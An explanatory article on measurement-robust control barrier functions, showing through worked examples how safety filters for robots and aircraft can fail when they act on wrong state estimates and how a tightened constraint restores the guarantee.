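# Measurement-robust control barrier functions under bounded state-estimation error

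## How does a barrier-function safety filter work, and what goes wrong when it sees only an estimate?

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function that measures a machine's safety margin, chosen so that some available command always keeps the margin from running out. Engineers use it to build a safety filter, a program between a controller and a machine that changes the controller's commands only when they would take the machine out of a set of safe states. The controller may be a human pilot, a hand-tuned program or a neural network. The standard guarantee assumes that the filter receives the machine's exact state, but real machines work from estimates computed from sensor readings. A filter built with a measurement-robust control barrier function, a variant designed for this situation, keeps the machine safe as long as the estimate is within a stated distance of the true state.

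Barrier-function filters already run on full-size machines. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) reported testing one on a modified F-16 jet with a human pilot, in fourteen scenarios over five flights. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position, and the filter kept the jet within them in every test.

### States, inputs and the safe set

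The state x of a machine is the list of numbers that, together with its future commands, determines how it will move. For a Segway rolling along a straight line there are four: position, forward speed, pitch angle and pitch rate. The input u is the command, which for the Segway is a torque at the wheels. The theory covers control-affine systems, whose state changes at the rate

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

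Here f(x) is the drift, the motion with no input, and g(x) determines how strongly and in which direction the input acts. Many vehicles and robots fit this form.

The designer describes safety with a single function h. The safe set C contains every state x where h(x) is at least zero, and h is zero on the boundary of C. For an aircraft with an altitude floor, h could be the altitude minus the floor. In this literature, a system is safe when C is forward invariant, meaning that the system never leaves C if it starts there. This definition covers only the hazards that the designer included in h, and a robot that never moves satisfies it.

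### The barrier condition

The filter works on the rate at which the margin changes. By the chain rule that rate is

ḣ = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u,

where L_f h is the gradient of h multiplied by f, and L_g h is the gradient of h multiplied by g. The drift term L_f h is the part of the change that comes from the system's own motion. The control term L_g h u is the part that the command can influence.

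In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved that C is forward invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every point of its boundary, provided the gradient of h does not vanish there. This condition is awkward as a design rule because it does not constrain the controller until the system reaches the boundary. A controller that acts only there switches abruptly and may chatter. Some earlier methods instead required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout C, so that the margin could never shrink. Under that rule, a robot could never move closer to a wall, even from far away.

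Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the compromise that is now standard. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate that depends on how much of it is left:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The rate function α is strictly increasing and α(0) = 0. Far inside C, the right-hand side is a large negative number, so the filter allows nearly any command. As h falls towards zero, the maximum rate at which it may decrease also falls to zero, so h may not decrease on the boundary.

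This condition keeps the system in C because h = 0 on the boundary, so the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0 there, which is Nagumo's requirement. Inside C, the common choice α(h) = γh, for a positive constant γ, gives ḣ ≥ −γh and hence h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt). A margin that starts positive can therefore decay towards zero but never reaches it in finite time.

The condition is also useful outside C, where h is negative and −α(h) is positive, so the margin has to grow. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) stress the practical value of this in their overview of the field, *Control Barrier Functions*, because noise or a modelling error may push a real system out of the safe set, and the same condition then drives it back.

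A function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the region of interest, at least one permitted input satisfies the condition. Some sensible-looking functions don't qualify, such as the distance from a wall for a car whose input is its acceleration. Here ḣ is minus the car's speed and does not contain the input, so at high speed close to the wall no command can satisfy the condition. The designer has to include speed in h, for instance by subtracting the stopping distance. If inputs have no limits, the condition can fail only at states where L_g h = 0, because the drift alone must satisfy it there. Input limits make a valid h much harder to find, which is partly why Singletary and colleagues blended the pilot's command with a fixed backup manoeuvre.

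### The filter as an optimisation problem

Let k_d(x) be the nominal command, the one the original controller would send. At each instant the filter solves

minimise ½‖u − k_d(x)‖² over u, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The constraint is linear in u because the dynamics are control-affine. Computers solve quadratic programs quickly. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, measured 0.26 milliseconds per step for a vehicle moving in a plane and 0.47 milliseconds for a quadrotor with twelve state variables.

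With one constraint and no input limits the solution needs no solver. Write ψ(x) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)k_d(x) + α(h(x)) for the amount by which the nominal command satisfies the condition. If ψ(x) ≥ 0, the filter passes the command through unchanged. If ψ(x) is negative, the filter sends

u = k_d(x) − ψ(x) L_g h(x)ᵀ / ‖L_g h(x)‖²,

which is the smallest correction that brings the condition back to equality.

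The safety theorem also limits how sharply the filtered command can vary with the state, usually by requiring Lipschitz continuity, so that the equations of motion have exactly one solution. The Lipschitz constant of a function over a region is the largest ratio of the change in its value to the change in its argument. For x² on the interval from 0 to 2, the constant is 4, the steepest slope in the interval. Moving from 1.9 to 2 can therefore change the value by at most 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the actual change, from 3.61 to 4, is 0.39. The constant depends on the region. It rises to 20 on the interval from 0 to 10, and x² has no Lipschitz constant over the whole real line. When the state is uncertain, these constants also bound the error that a given state error can cause in anything computed from the state.

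### A robot and a wall

Consider a robot on a straight track with a wall at 2 metres. Its state x is its position and its input is its velocity, so ẋ = u. There is no drift: f = 0 and g = 1. The margin is the distance to the wall, h(x) = 2 − x, which gives L_f h = 0 and L_g h = −1. With α(h) = h, the barrier condition becomes −u ≥ −(2 − x), or

u ≤ 2 − x.

The robot's speed towards the wall, in metres per second, must not exceed its remaining distance in metres, 2 − x. Its nominal command is a constant 1 m/s, so the filter sends the smaller of 1 and 2 − x.

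Starting from x = 0, the robot travels at full speed for one second, until the constraint begins to bind at x = 1. From then on, its speed is proportional to the distance left to 2 metres. Its position follows x(t) = 2 − e^(−(t−1)), which approaches 2 metres without reaching it.

The choice of α determines when and how hard the robot brakes. With α(h) = 5h, the constraint is u ≤ 5(2 − x), and the robot keeps its full speed until it is 20 centimetres from the wall. It then initially brakes at 5 m/s², compared with 1 m/s² for α(h) = h, but the end point is the same.

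### The same filter with a wrong estimate

Now let the filter receive an estimate x̂ instead of x. The error e is the difference between them, so that x̂ = x + e, and δ = ‖e‖ is its size. Suppose the position reading is always 0.4 metres too low, which makes e = −0.4. The filter has no access to x, so it enforces u ≤ 2 − x̂. In terms of the true position that is

u ≤ 2.4 − x.

The robot now keeps its full speed until its true position is 1.4 metres. It reaches the wall about 2.3 seconds after the start, still moving at 0.4 m/s. If the wall did not physically stop it, the robot would continue past it and approach 2.4 metres.

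| Time | True position, exact state | True position, estimate 0.4 m too low | Estimated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 0.60 m |
| 2 s | 1.63 m | 1.85 m | 1.45 m |
| 3 s | 1.86 m | 2.20 m | 1.80 m |
| 5 s | 1.98 m | 2.37 m | 1.97 m |

The values in the last column never exceed 2 metres. An engineer reading the robot's log would see a positive margin at every moment and a filter that always satisfied its constraint. Although h(x̂(t)) ≥ 0 holds for the estimated state at all times, h(x(t)) ≥ 0 fails for the true state after 2.3 seconds, and the robot hits the wall.

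The proof fails because Nagumo's requirement does not hold at the true boundary, x = 2. There the filter permits a velocity of 0.4 m/s, which makes ḣ = −0.4. The filter also fails to drive the robot back into C. If someone pushed the robot to 2.6 metres, the filter would bring it back only to 2.4. A more cautious α would not help, because for any γ the constraint u ≤ γ(2 − x̂) lets the robot advance until x̂ reaches 2, so a smaller γ only delays the crossing.

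The sign of the error matters as much as its size. If the reading were 0.4 metres too high, the robot would stop short at 1.6 metres, which is safe but wastes space. Usually nobody knows the sign in advance.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) observe in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* that a controller acting on x̂ behaves like one that knows x but has a disturbance added to its command. Near the wall, the correct command is 2 − x and the robot receives 2.4 − x, so the disturbance is 0.4 m/s. The filtered command has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in this example, so a position error of 0.4 metres changes it by at most 0.4 m/s. A filter whose command changed more steeply with position could turn the same error into a larger disturbance.

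### Why even the estimate may not stay safe

The robot's estimate stayed inside the safe set because its error was constant, so x̂ moved at exactly the velocity u that the filter had chosen. In general, the error changes over time, and x̂ moves differently from the true state. Many machines use an observer, an algorithm that estimates the state over time from a model and a stream of measurements. Agrawal and Panagou (2022), in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, give such an estimate its own equation of motion, which depends on the incoming measurements as well as on the input. A constraint built from f and g leaves out the effect of those measurements, so it does not guarantee that the estimate stays inside the safe set.

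Suppose the robot is at 2.3 metres, its estimated position is 1.9, and a new measurement corrects the estimate to 2.3. The estimated margin jumps from 0.1 to −0.3, although no command caused the change. An unprotected filter fed by an observer may therefore guarantee neither claim. For this reason, Agrawal and Panagou define safety for the observer and controller as a pair. The pair is safe if the true state stays in the safe set when the controller acts only on the estimate and the measurements. They add that an observer and a controller designed separately can fail this test even without disturbances.

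### The failure on real machines

The robot and the wall simplify an experiment from *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), in which Cosner, Singletary and colleagues drove a Segway at 1 m/s towards a limit of 2 metres, with the same h(x) = 2 − x. A Segway has to balance as well as stop, so their filter also checked that a backup controller could always bring it upright within the limit. In simulation, they subtracted 0.4 metres from the true position to produce the estimate. The simulated Segway left the safe set after 3 seconds, while the estimate stayed inside. On the physical Segway, they took the position from a camera-based tracking system and added no artificial error. The true state still left the safe set, after 6.7 seconds, while the estimate stayed inside.

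Errors in a measured angle can also make a filter fail. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier simulation that limited a Segway's pitch angle and pitch rate and shifted the measured angle by a constant 0.2. The standard filter let the true trajectory leave the safe set. It failed again when the simulation replaced the constant offset with the errors of a model trained to estimate position and pitch from camera images.

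Errors that build up over time cause similar problems. Rober and colleagues tested a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18 percent. For the robot at the wall, a steady 18 percent shortfall would mean x̂ = 0.82x, and the filter would let it approach 2/0.82, or about 2.44 metres. The researchers also shifted the Go2's sideways position estimate by 15 centimetres and sent it past two obstacles. With a standard filter, it collided in three of ten runs. From some starting positions, the shift put the estimate on the opposite side of an obstacle from the robot, so the filter corrected too little; from others, the robot was further along its path than estimated. A filter that allowed for the error avoided both obstacles in all ten runs.

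There were only ten runs, and part of the error was deliberate, so the three collisions are weak evidence of how often such robots crash in ordinary use. The same team's simulations better show how the risk grows with the error. In 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights per setting, the standard filter allowed a collision in 0.1 percent of flights when the error parameter was 0.1, and in 17.7 percent when it was 0.3. The filter still helped at the larger setting, where 81.9 percent of flights without it had a collision.

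### What a guarantee about the true state requires

No filter can guarantee that the true state is safe if the error in x̂ can be arbitrarily large. A reading of 1 metre, for example, would be compatible with a robot already at the wall. The filter therefore has to be given a limit on the error. In *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026) express this limit as a bounded region around each estimate and call the estimate consistent when the true state lies in that region. In the simplest case, the region is a ball whose radius ε is the assumed error bound, and the estimate is consistent whenever δ ≤ ε.

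A command is then certain to satisfy the barrier condition at the true state if it satisfies the condition at every safe state in the region. Suppose the robot's reading is 1.2 metres and ε = 0.4. Its true position may be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.6 metres, and the velocity limit 2 − x falls from 1.2 m/s to 0.4 m/s across that range. Only commands of at most 0.4 m/s are acceptable at every possible position, but the unprotected filter would allow 0.8 m/s. Checking every possible state is harder when the state has many dimensions. The measurement-robust condition avoids this search by evaluating the constraint once, at x̂, and subtracting a margin proportional to ε.

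## How does the measurement-robust condition protect the true state?

Work on barrier-function filters for imperfect measurements predates the measurement-robust condition. In *Robust Constrained Stabilization Control Using Control Lyapunov and Control Barrier Function*, Takano and Yamakita (2018) addressed measurement noise by combining a quadratic-program controller with an unscented Kalman filter, an observer for nonlinear systems. According to *Observer based Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Systems* (2025), this combination can reduce the effects of disturbances and measurement noise. Dean and colleagues point out that this line of work assumes exact knowledge of how the input acts on the system. That is a problem when the state is uncertain, because the effect of the input, g(x), usually depends on the state.

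In *Realizable Set Invariance Conditions for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Gurriet, Nilsson and colleagues (2019) derived safety conditions that allow for sensing errors, actuation errors and the delays of a digital controller. In *Applied Safety Critical Control*, Gurriet (2020) states the full condition that a command is safe only if it is safe for every state consistent with the estimate. He also enlarges the set of possible states by the distance the system can travel between updates. For a robot moving at 1 m/s with 250 updates a second, this adds 4 to 8 millimetres, depending on how long each computation takes.

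### One command for every possible state

Dean and colleagues start from the same requirement. Let y be a measurement, such as a camera image, and let X(y) be the set of states consistent with it. The filter needs a single command u that satisfies

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X(y).

The condition requires one command that is safe for every possible state, which is stricter than requiring a safe command for each state. Suppose a robot is driving towards a narrow post and cannot tell whether it is slightly left or right of the post. Steering left is safe in the first case and steering right in the second, but the robot has to choose one command for both. It may have to brake instead, although it could drive past the post if it knew its position.

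For any one state, the requirement is a linear constraint on u, as in the standard filter. But u must now satisfy this constraint for every state in X(y), which usually contains infinitely many. To check a command, the filter would have to find the state at which that command does worst. This means minimising over x, and because f, g and h are generally nonlinear, there may be several local minima. The worst state also changes with the command, so the filter would have to run this search inside the optimisation that chooses u, many times a second. Gurriet calls the closely related problem with uncertain model parameters numerically intractable in general. He makes it solvable by enclosing the possible values of the drift and control terms in polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces. Dean and colleagues use Lipschitz constants instead.

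### Deriving the margin

Write c(x, u) for the left-hand side of the requirement:

c(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)).

The true state is protected if c(x, u) ≥ 0, but the filter can only compute c(x̂, u). The derivation bounds the difference between the two by treating each of the three terms separately, assuming that the true state lies within ε of the estimate.

The drift term can change by at most its Lipschitz constant times the distance between x and x̂:

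|L_f h(x̂) − L_f h(x)| ≤ 𝔏_Lfh ε.

The same argument applies to the term that sets how fast the safety margin may shrink:

|α(h(x̂)) − α(h(x))| ≤ 𝔏_αh ε.

In the control term, the error affects L_g h, which is then multiplied by the command. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

|L_g h(x̂)u − L_g h(x)u| ≤ ‖L_g h(x̂) − L_g h(x)‖ ‖u‖ ≤ 𝔏_Lgh ε‖u‖.

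Adding the three bounds gives

c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − ε(𝔏_Lfh + 𝔏_αh + 𝔏_Lgh‖u‖).

If the right-hand side is at least zero, then so is c(x, u), wherever in the ball the true state is. The filter therefore enforces

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u − ε(𝔏_Lfh + 𝔏_αh + 𝔏_Lgh‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

A function h is a measurement-robust control barrier function (MR-CBF) if, for every measurement and estimate that a state in C can produce, some command satisfies this constraint with strict inequality. Dean and colleagues proved that any Lipschitz continuous controller that satisfies the constraint for all these measurements and estimates keeps the true state in C. The bound ε may depend on the measurement, so a designer could use a larger value for a dark image than for a bright one. When ε = 0, the constraint reduces to the standard one.

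Since c(x, u) ≥ 0 at the true state, the true margin obeys ḣ ≥ −α(h), and by the standard barrier theorem a true state that starts in C stays in C. The proof doesn't use an equation of motion for x̂, so the guarantee holds even if the estimate leaves C or jumps when a new measurement arrives, as long as it stays within ε of the true state and the filter can still find a command. The second requirement is restrictive because, as Rober and colleagues note, an ordinary control barrier function need not be a measurement-robust one.

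A designer can tighten the second of the three bounds. Hu (2023), in the lecture notes *Control Barrier Functions for Safety of Perception-Based Control, Part II*, replaces it with the smallest value of α(h(x)) within the ball. Because α is increasing, this is α of the smallest margin in the ball, which is easy to find when h is a distance. The difference can be large. For the robot and the wall from the previous section, with α(h) = h³, a reading of 1.2 metres and ε = 0.4, the smallest possible margin is 0.4 metres, so Hu's version allows 0.4³ = 0.064 m/s towards the wall. The slope of h³ reaches 12 for margins of up to 2 metres, so the Lipschitz version subtracts 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 from 0.8³ = 0.512, which would make the robot reverse at about 4.3 m/s.

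### Why larger commands need a larger margin

The term 𝔏_Lgh ε‖u‖ is needed because the filter uses L_g h to determine which commands increase the margin and by how much. If L_g h varies with the state, an error in the state estimate makes some of that information wrong, and the resulting harm is proportional to the size of the command.

For a robot that moves freely in a plane (ẋ = u) near a round post with a radius of 0.5 metres, h can be the distance to the post's surface. L_g h is then a unit vector pointing away from the post's centre, and its direction changes faster the closer the robot is. With ε = 0.1, an estimate may lie up to 0.1 metres inside the post, so the Lipschitz constant of L_g h over the region that includes such estimates is 1/0.4 = 2.5 per metre. Each metre per second of commanded speed therefore raises the required margin by 0.25 m/s, whatever its direction.

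Suppose the estimated distance to the post is 0.3 metres and α(h) = h. The standard filter allows the robot to move straight at the post at up to 0.3 m/s and sideways at any speed. The measurement-robust filter allows up to 0.16 m/s straight at the post and up to 0.8 m/s sideways. It limits the sideways speed because a direction that looks sideways from x̂ may lead slightly towards the post from x. It doesn't limit motion directly away from the post.

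The size of the command also changes the kind of problem the filter has to solve. The standard constraint is linear in u. In the plane, it allows every command on one side of a straight line. Subtracting 0.25‖u‖ bends that line into one branch of a hyperbola. The constraint now has the form

𝔏_Lgh ε‖u‖ ≤ (a linear function of u),

which is a second-order cone constraint. The name comes from the set of points (q₀, q₁) with q₀ ≥ ‖q₁‖, which is a cone. Minimising the distance to the nominal command under such a constraint is a second-order cone program. To reach the standard form, Dean and colleagues introduce an extra variable t with ‖u‖² ≤ 2t, so that the quadratic objective becomes linear in t and u.

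These programs take more computation to solve than quadratic programs, but they are still convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Cosner and colleagues solved one 250 times a second on their Segway's onboard computer, with five decision variables, four linear constraints and six cone constraints.

A quadratic program can replace the cone program in two cases. If L_g h is constant, 𝔏_Lgh = 0 and the ‖u‖ term disappears. If the machine has a single input, ‖u‖ is |u|, and the constraint splits into two linear ones, one with +u in place of |u| and one with −u.

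### The robot and the wall with a tightened filter

For the robot on the track, where h(x) = 2 − x, the drift term is zero and the control term has the constant coefficient −1, so both of their Lipschitz constants are zero. With α(h) = h, the remaining constant is 𝔏_αh = 1. For ε = 0.4 the margin is 0.4, and the filter becomes

u ≤ 2 − x̂ − 0.4.

Suppose again that the reading is always 0.4 metres too low. Substituting x̂ = x − 0.4 gives u ≤ 2 − x, which is exactly what a filter with perfect information would enforce. The robot approaches 2 metres and gets no further. Other errors within the bound leave it further from the wall:

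| Constant error e | Position approached with the standard filter | Position approached with the tightened filter |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 m | 2.4 m | 2.0 m |
| 0 | 2.0 m | 1.6 m |
| +0.4 m | 1.6 m | 1.2 m |

Here the tightened filter is no more cautious than the ideal requirement. At a reading of 1.2 metres, it allows 0.4 m/s, the same limit found by checking every position between 0.8 and 1.6 metres. The limits agree because every function involved is linear, which makes the three bounds exact. As with the standard filter, choosing α(h) = γh changes the braking but not the end point, because γ also multiplies the margin.

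### Does one measurement have to determine the whole state?

Dean and colleagues assume that y = p(x), where p is an unknown but fixed function with a Lipschitz continuous inverse. Every measurement then corresponds to exactly one state, and the estimator approximates this inverse. Hu calls this "a very strong assumption". For example, a single photograph of a Segway may show its position and pitch angle but contains little information about how fast the angle is changing. He also objects that the surroundings have to be static. If someone moves a chair in the background, the image changes although the robot's state does not, so y is no longer a function of x alone.

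The safety proof uses only the inequality ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, so it does not need the inverse, and Cosner and colleagues restate the theorem without assuming that one exists. The assumption still matters because it makes a small ε plausible. If a measurement is consistent with any speed between −1 and 1 m/s, no estimate computed from that measurement alone can have an error bound below 1 m/s, and a bound that large may make the filter useless.

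Hu points out that if the error is a continuous function of the state and C is closed and bounded, the error has a maximum over C. A finite ε therefore exists, but this argument doesn't give its value, which the filter requires.

### Does the error have to be a fixed function of the state?

In the theorem, the error e(x) depends only on the state x, so a robot that returns to the same state always gets the same reading. Real sensors do not behave like this, but Dean and colleagues make the assumption so that the robot, sensor and filter together become an ordinary differential equation in x, to which the standard theorem applies directly.

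The guarantee is only slightly weaker when the error varies over time but stays within ε. The derivation compares x and x̂ at a single instant, so it gives ḣ ≥ −α(h) at every instant, regardless of earlier errors. The true state still stays in C if the equation of motion has a solution and the bounds also hold slightly beyond the edge of C. For example, a robot at the wall would still not pass 2 metres if its reading wandered unpredictably between 0.4 metres too low and 0.4 metres too high.

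If the error has no hard limit, as with a normal distribution, no finite ε is certain to contain it. Dean and colleagues leave the stochastic case to future work. Gurriet suggests choosing a set that contains the error with high probability, but that probability applies to each instant separately. If the error lies in the set 99.9 percent of the time, it will still fall outside about 15 times a minute on average when the filter runs 250 times a second.

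### Where do the Lipschitz constants have to hold?

The theorem takes the Lipschitz constants over the safe set C, but the proof compares the true state with the estimate, which can lie outside C. The guarantee can fail as a result.

Suppose that a soft buffer begins at the 2-metre limit and pushes the robot back at a speed of 10(x − 2) m/s once it has passed the limit. Inside C, the buffer does nothing, so the drift term is zero and its Lipschitz constant over C is zero. The filter then uses the same margin of 0.4 as before. Let the robot start at 1.9 metres with a reading that is 0.4 metres too high, so that x̂ = 2.3. At the estimate, the model predicts a push of 3 m/s away from the limit. The constraint becomes

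3 − u − 0.4 ≥ 0.3,

which allows any velocity up to 2.3 m/s towards the limit. The nominal command of 1 m/s passes unchanged. In reality the robot hasn't reached the buffer, nothing pushes it back, and it drives out of the safe set, even though the error never exceeded ε.

The remedy is to compute the constants over a region that contains both the safe states and all the estimates they can produce. In this example, the constant for the drift term then rises from 0 to 10 and the margin from 0.4 to 4.4, so the filter requires the robot to reverse at 1.7 m/s or more. Cosner and colleagues avoid the gap in their Segway constraints by defining the constants over the whole state space. This works only for functions that have constants valid everywhere in that space.

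### Is the filtered command Lipschitz continuous?

Like the standard theorem, this one requires a Lipschitz continuous controller. Earlier work had established this property for the standard quadratic program. Dean and colleagues note that the existing proof methods do not apply to the cone program because the norm ‖u‖ has a kink at u = 0, and they leave open whether its controller is Lipschitz continuous.

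They do prove the property for a relaxed program, which adds a slack variable s. The filter minimises

½‖u − k_d(x̂)‖² + ps²

subject to the same constraint with −α(h(x̂)) − s on the right-hand side. A positive s loosens the constraint, and the large constant p makes this expensive. The relaxed program always has a solution, since a large enough s satisfies any constraint. The continuity proof needs ε to be nonzero for every measurement. It also needs 𝔏_Lgh to be nonzero, but when that constant is zero the problem is a quadratic program anyway.

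The relaxed program need not keep the machine safe. Its quadratic penalty allows small violations even when a command that satisfies the original constraint is available, because the first small amount of slack costs almost nothing. For the robot at the wall, the nominal command is 1 m/s and the limit is 1.6 − x̂. Whenever the limit is below the nominal command, the relaxed filter exceeds it by

s = (1 − (1.6 − x̂))/(1 + 2p).

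With the reading 0.4 metres too low, the robot now approaches 2 + 1/(2p) metres. It ends up 5 millimetres past the limit for p = 100, which a designer could cover by adding that much to the margin, but half a metre past it for p = 1.

Dean and colleagues acknowledge that the relaxed controller may violate the constraint, and suggest analysing small violations with projection-to-state safety, a method for bounding how far a disturbance can push a system out of its safe set. Hu describes the relaxed program as the one engineers implement. The 2020 paper therefore proves that any Lipschitz controller satisfying the constraint is safe, but the controller it proves to be Lipschitz is the relaxed one, which might not satisfy the constraint. It leaves open whether the unrelaxed cone program gives a controller that is both safe and Lipschitz.

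Mestres and Cortes (2023) later narrowed this gap in *Feasibility and Regularity Analysis of Safe Stabilizing Controllers under Uncertainty*. They study controllers that must satisfy two second-order cone constraints, one for safety and one for stability. Their uncertainty is in the model and the barrier function rather than in the state, but their safety constraint has the same mathematical form. They prove that a smooth safe controller exists if the two constraints can be met together throughout the safe set. They also prove that the controller with the smallest command is point-Lipschitz, meaning that around each state x₀, the command changes by at most a constant times the distance from x₀.

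A safety filter minimises the size of its correction, u − k_d, rather than the size of u. With the correction as the unknown, the problem has the general form that Mestres and Cortes analyse, so their result should carry over if the nominal controller is sufficiently regular. However, point-Lipschitz continuity is weaker than the property in the theorem. It rules out jumps in the command, so the equation of motion has a solution, but there may be more than one. This matters little for safety because ḣ ≥ −α(h) holds along every solution.

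### What if the constants come from samples?

The filter requires numerical values for the three Lipschitz constants. In their Segway simulation, Dean and colleagues evaluated the relevant functions on a grid of states around the upright equilibrium and took the steepest slope between any two adjacent grid points. Cosner and colleagues derived some of their constants from the equations of motion. For the others, they sampled states in simulation and took the largest numerical gradient.

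The slope between two sampled points is an average over the segment that joins them, so it never exceeds the true Lipschitz constant and is usually lower. For x² on the interval from 0 to 2, the true constant is 4, but a grid with a spacing of 0.5 gives 3.5 and a spacing of 0.1 gives 3.9. If a function has a narrow steep section between grid points, the estimate can be much too low. Comparing neighbours only along the axes can also underestimate the constant. With four state variables, a function that rises with slope 1 along every axis has slope 2 along the diagonal. A grid around the equilibrium also gives no information about states far from it.

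The proof requires upper bounds on these constants, but sampling gives lower bounds. The theorem therefore guarantees safety only if the true constants are no larger than the sampled ones, which sampling alone cannot confirm. Underestimating the constants has the same effect as using a smaller ε. If all three are 10 percent too low, the margin is 10 percent too small, and a filter designed for an error of 0.4 metres is guaranteed to tolerate an error of only 0.36 metres. For the robot at the wall, a reading that is 0.4 metres too low would then bring it to 2.04 metres.

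In practice, other parts of the margin may cover the shortfall. The derivation adds three worst cases that rarely occur together and applies the steepest slope in the whole region at every state. This probably helps explain why the measurement-robust filters kept both Segways safe. But the spare margin varies between systems, and a successful run doesn't measure how large it is.

A bound on how quickly the slope changes would restore the guarantee. The slope of x² changes at a rate of 2, and with a grid spacing of 0.5, every point on the interval is within 0.25 of the middle of a grid segment. Adding 2 × 0.25 to the sampled 3.5 gives 4, the true constant. For a Segway, the designer would have to derive this bound from the equations of motion, which is harder than sampling. Cosner and colleagues list methods for determining the constants as future work.

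## What does the protection cost as the error bound grows?

Raising ε reduces the machine's performance, because the filter slows it earlier and keeps it further from the edge of the safe set. The safety guarantee still holds as long as some command satisfies the filter's constraint. If ε is large enough, there may be no such command, and the guarantee no longer holds because its proof assumes that one always exists.

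### Ground lost in front of the wall

For the robot on the track, the tightened filter enforces u ≤ 2 − x̂ − ε, so the robot comes to rest where x̂ = 2 − ε. Since x̂ = x + e, its true resting position is

x = 2 − ε − e.

For ε = 0.4, the robot therefore stops between 1.2 and 2 metres. It stops ε + e metres short of where it would stop with a filter that used its true position, a loss of between zero and 2ε. The loss is greatest when the estimate is too high, an error that would stop the robot early even without the margin. No filter that uses only the current estimate can avoid this loss, because the robot may already be at the wall when its estimated position is 2 − ε.

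The loss matters most for tasks close to the boundary. If the robot has to reach a charging point 10 centimetres from the wall whatever the error within the bound, then 2 − 2ε must be at least 1.9, so ε can be at most 5 centimetres. The robot also takes longer to get to places it can still reach. With an exact reading, it gets to 1.5 metres in 1.7 seconds under the standard filter and in 2.9 seconds under the tightened filter with ε = 0.4. If someone parks it at 1.9 metres, the tightened filter drives it back to 1.6 metres.

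In open space, the added flight time can be small. Rober and colleagues tested a related filter that uses the lowest value of L_f h + α(h) over all the possible states, though they did not test the measurement-robust filter itself. In simulation, a quadrotor flying around a single obstacle with the related filter took an average of 4.53 seconds when the error parameter was 0.1 and 4.58 seconds when it was 0.3. With the standard filter, it averaged 4.50 seconds at both settings.

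Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot in a corridor, which leaves less room. The walls were at −1 and 1, and the reference path swung past both. Their filter uses a different margin, which depends on the size of the control term. When they set its parameters high and the actual error was only 0.1, the robot stayed near the centre line instead of following the path.

### When is the margin the same as moving the wall?

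If L_f h and L_g h are constant and α(h) = γh, the tightened constraint becomes

L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −γ(h(x̂) − 𝔏_h ε),

where 𝔏_h is the Lipschitz constant of h. This is the standard constraint for the function h − 𝔏_h ε. When h is a distance, 𝔏_h = 1, and an engineer could get exactly the same behaviour by telling the standard filter that the wall is ε closer. The robot on the track is such a case.

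The equivalence no longer holds when the drift varies. Suppose the robot is a boat in a current that speeds up towards the 2-metre limit, so that ẋ = x + u. The Lipschitz constant of the drift term is 1, and with α(h) = h the total margin is 2ε. The boat settles at 2 − 2(ε + e). For ε = 0.4, that means 2, 1.2 or 0.4 metres for errors of −0.4, 0 and 0.4 metres. Moving the wall to 1.6 metres and using the standard filter would be unsafe, because with a reading 0.4 metres too low the filter would underestimate both the position and the current, and the boat would settle at 2.4 metres. A steeper α reduces the loss in this example. With α(h) = 5h, the boat settles 1.2(ε + e) metres from the limit instead of 2(ε + e), although it has to brake harder.

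When α is curved, the Lipschitz margin can be much larger than necessary. For the robot on the track with α(h) = h³ and ε = 0.4, the Lipschitz margin of 4.8 stops the robot where (2 − x̂)³ = 4.8, at a reading of about 0.31 metres. Hu's version of the bound would let it continue to 1.6 metres. The Lipschitz version stops it about 1.3 metres earlier because it applies the steep slope of h³ far from the wall to states near the wall, where h³ is almost flat.

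When L_g h varies, the margin also grows with the size of the command, as it does for the robot near the post with a radius of 0.5 metres. The Lipschitz constant of L_g h in that example is 1/(0.5 − ε) per metre. At an estimated distance of 0.3 metres from the surface, with α(h) = h, the filter allows these speeds:

| ε | Straight at the post | Sideways | Directly away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 m/s | no limit | no limit |
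| 0.10 m | 0.16 m/s | 0.80 m/s | no limit |
| 0.20 m | 0.06 m/s | 0.15 m/s | no limit |
| 0.28 m | 0.009 m/s | 0.016 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

Doubling ε from 0.1 to 0.2 metres cuts the allowed sideways speed by a factor of more than five. Moving the post's surface by ε instead would slow the approach but not limit sideways motion. At ε = 0.28 metres, the filter limits even a retreat, because each metre per second of commanded speed raises the required margin by 1.27 m/s but raises the control term by at most 1 m/s.

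### When no command satisfies the constraint

The last row of the table is close to the point where the filter runs out of commands. To find this point in general, write the command as u = sv, where s is its size and v is a direction of length 1. The two terms that contain the command are then

L_g h(x̂)u − 𝔏_Lgh ε‖u‖ = s(L_g h(x̂)v − 𝔏_Lgh ε).

The best direction is the one aligned with L_g h, which gives s(‖L_g h(x̂)‖ − 𝔏_Lgh ε). If the bracket is positive, a large enough s satisfies any constraint. If it is zero or negative, no command does better than u = 0, and the drift has to meet the condition alone:

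L_f h(x̂) + α(h(x̂)) > ε(𝔏_Lfh + 𝔏_αh).

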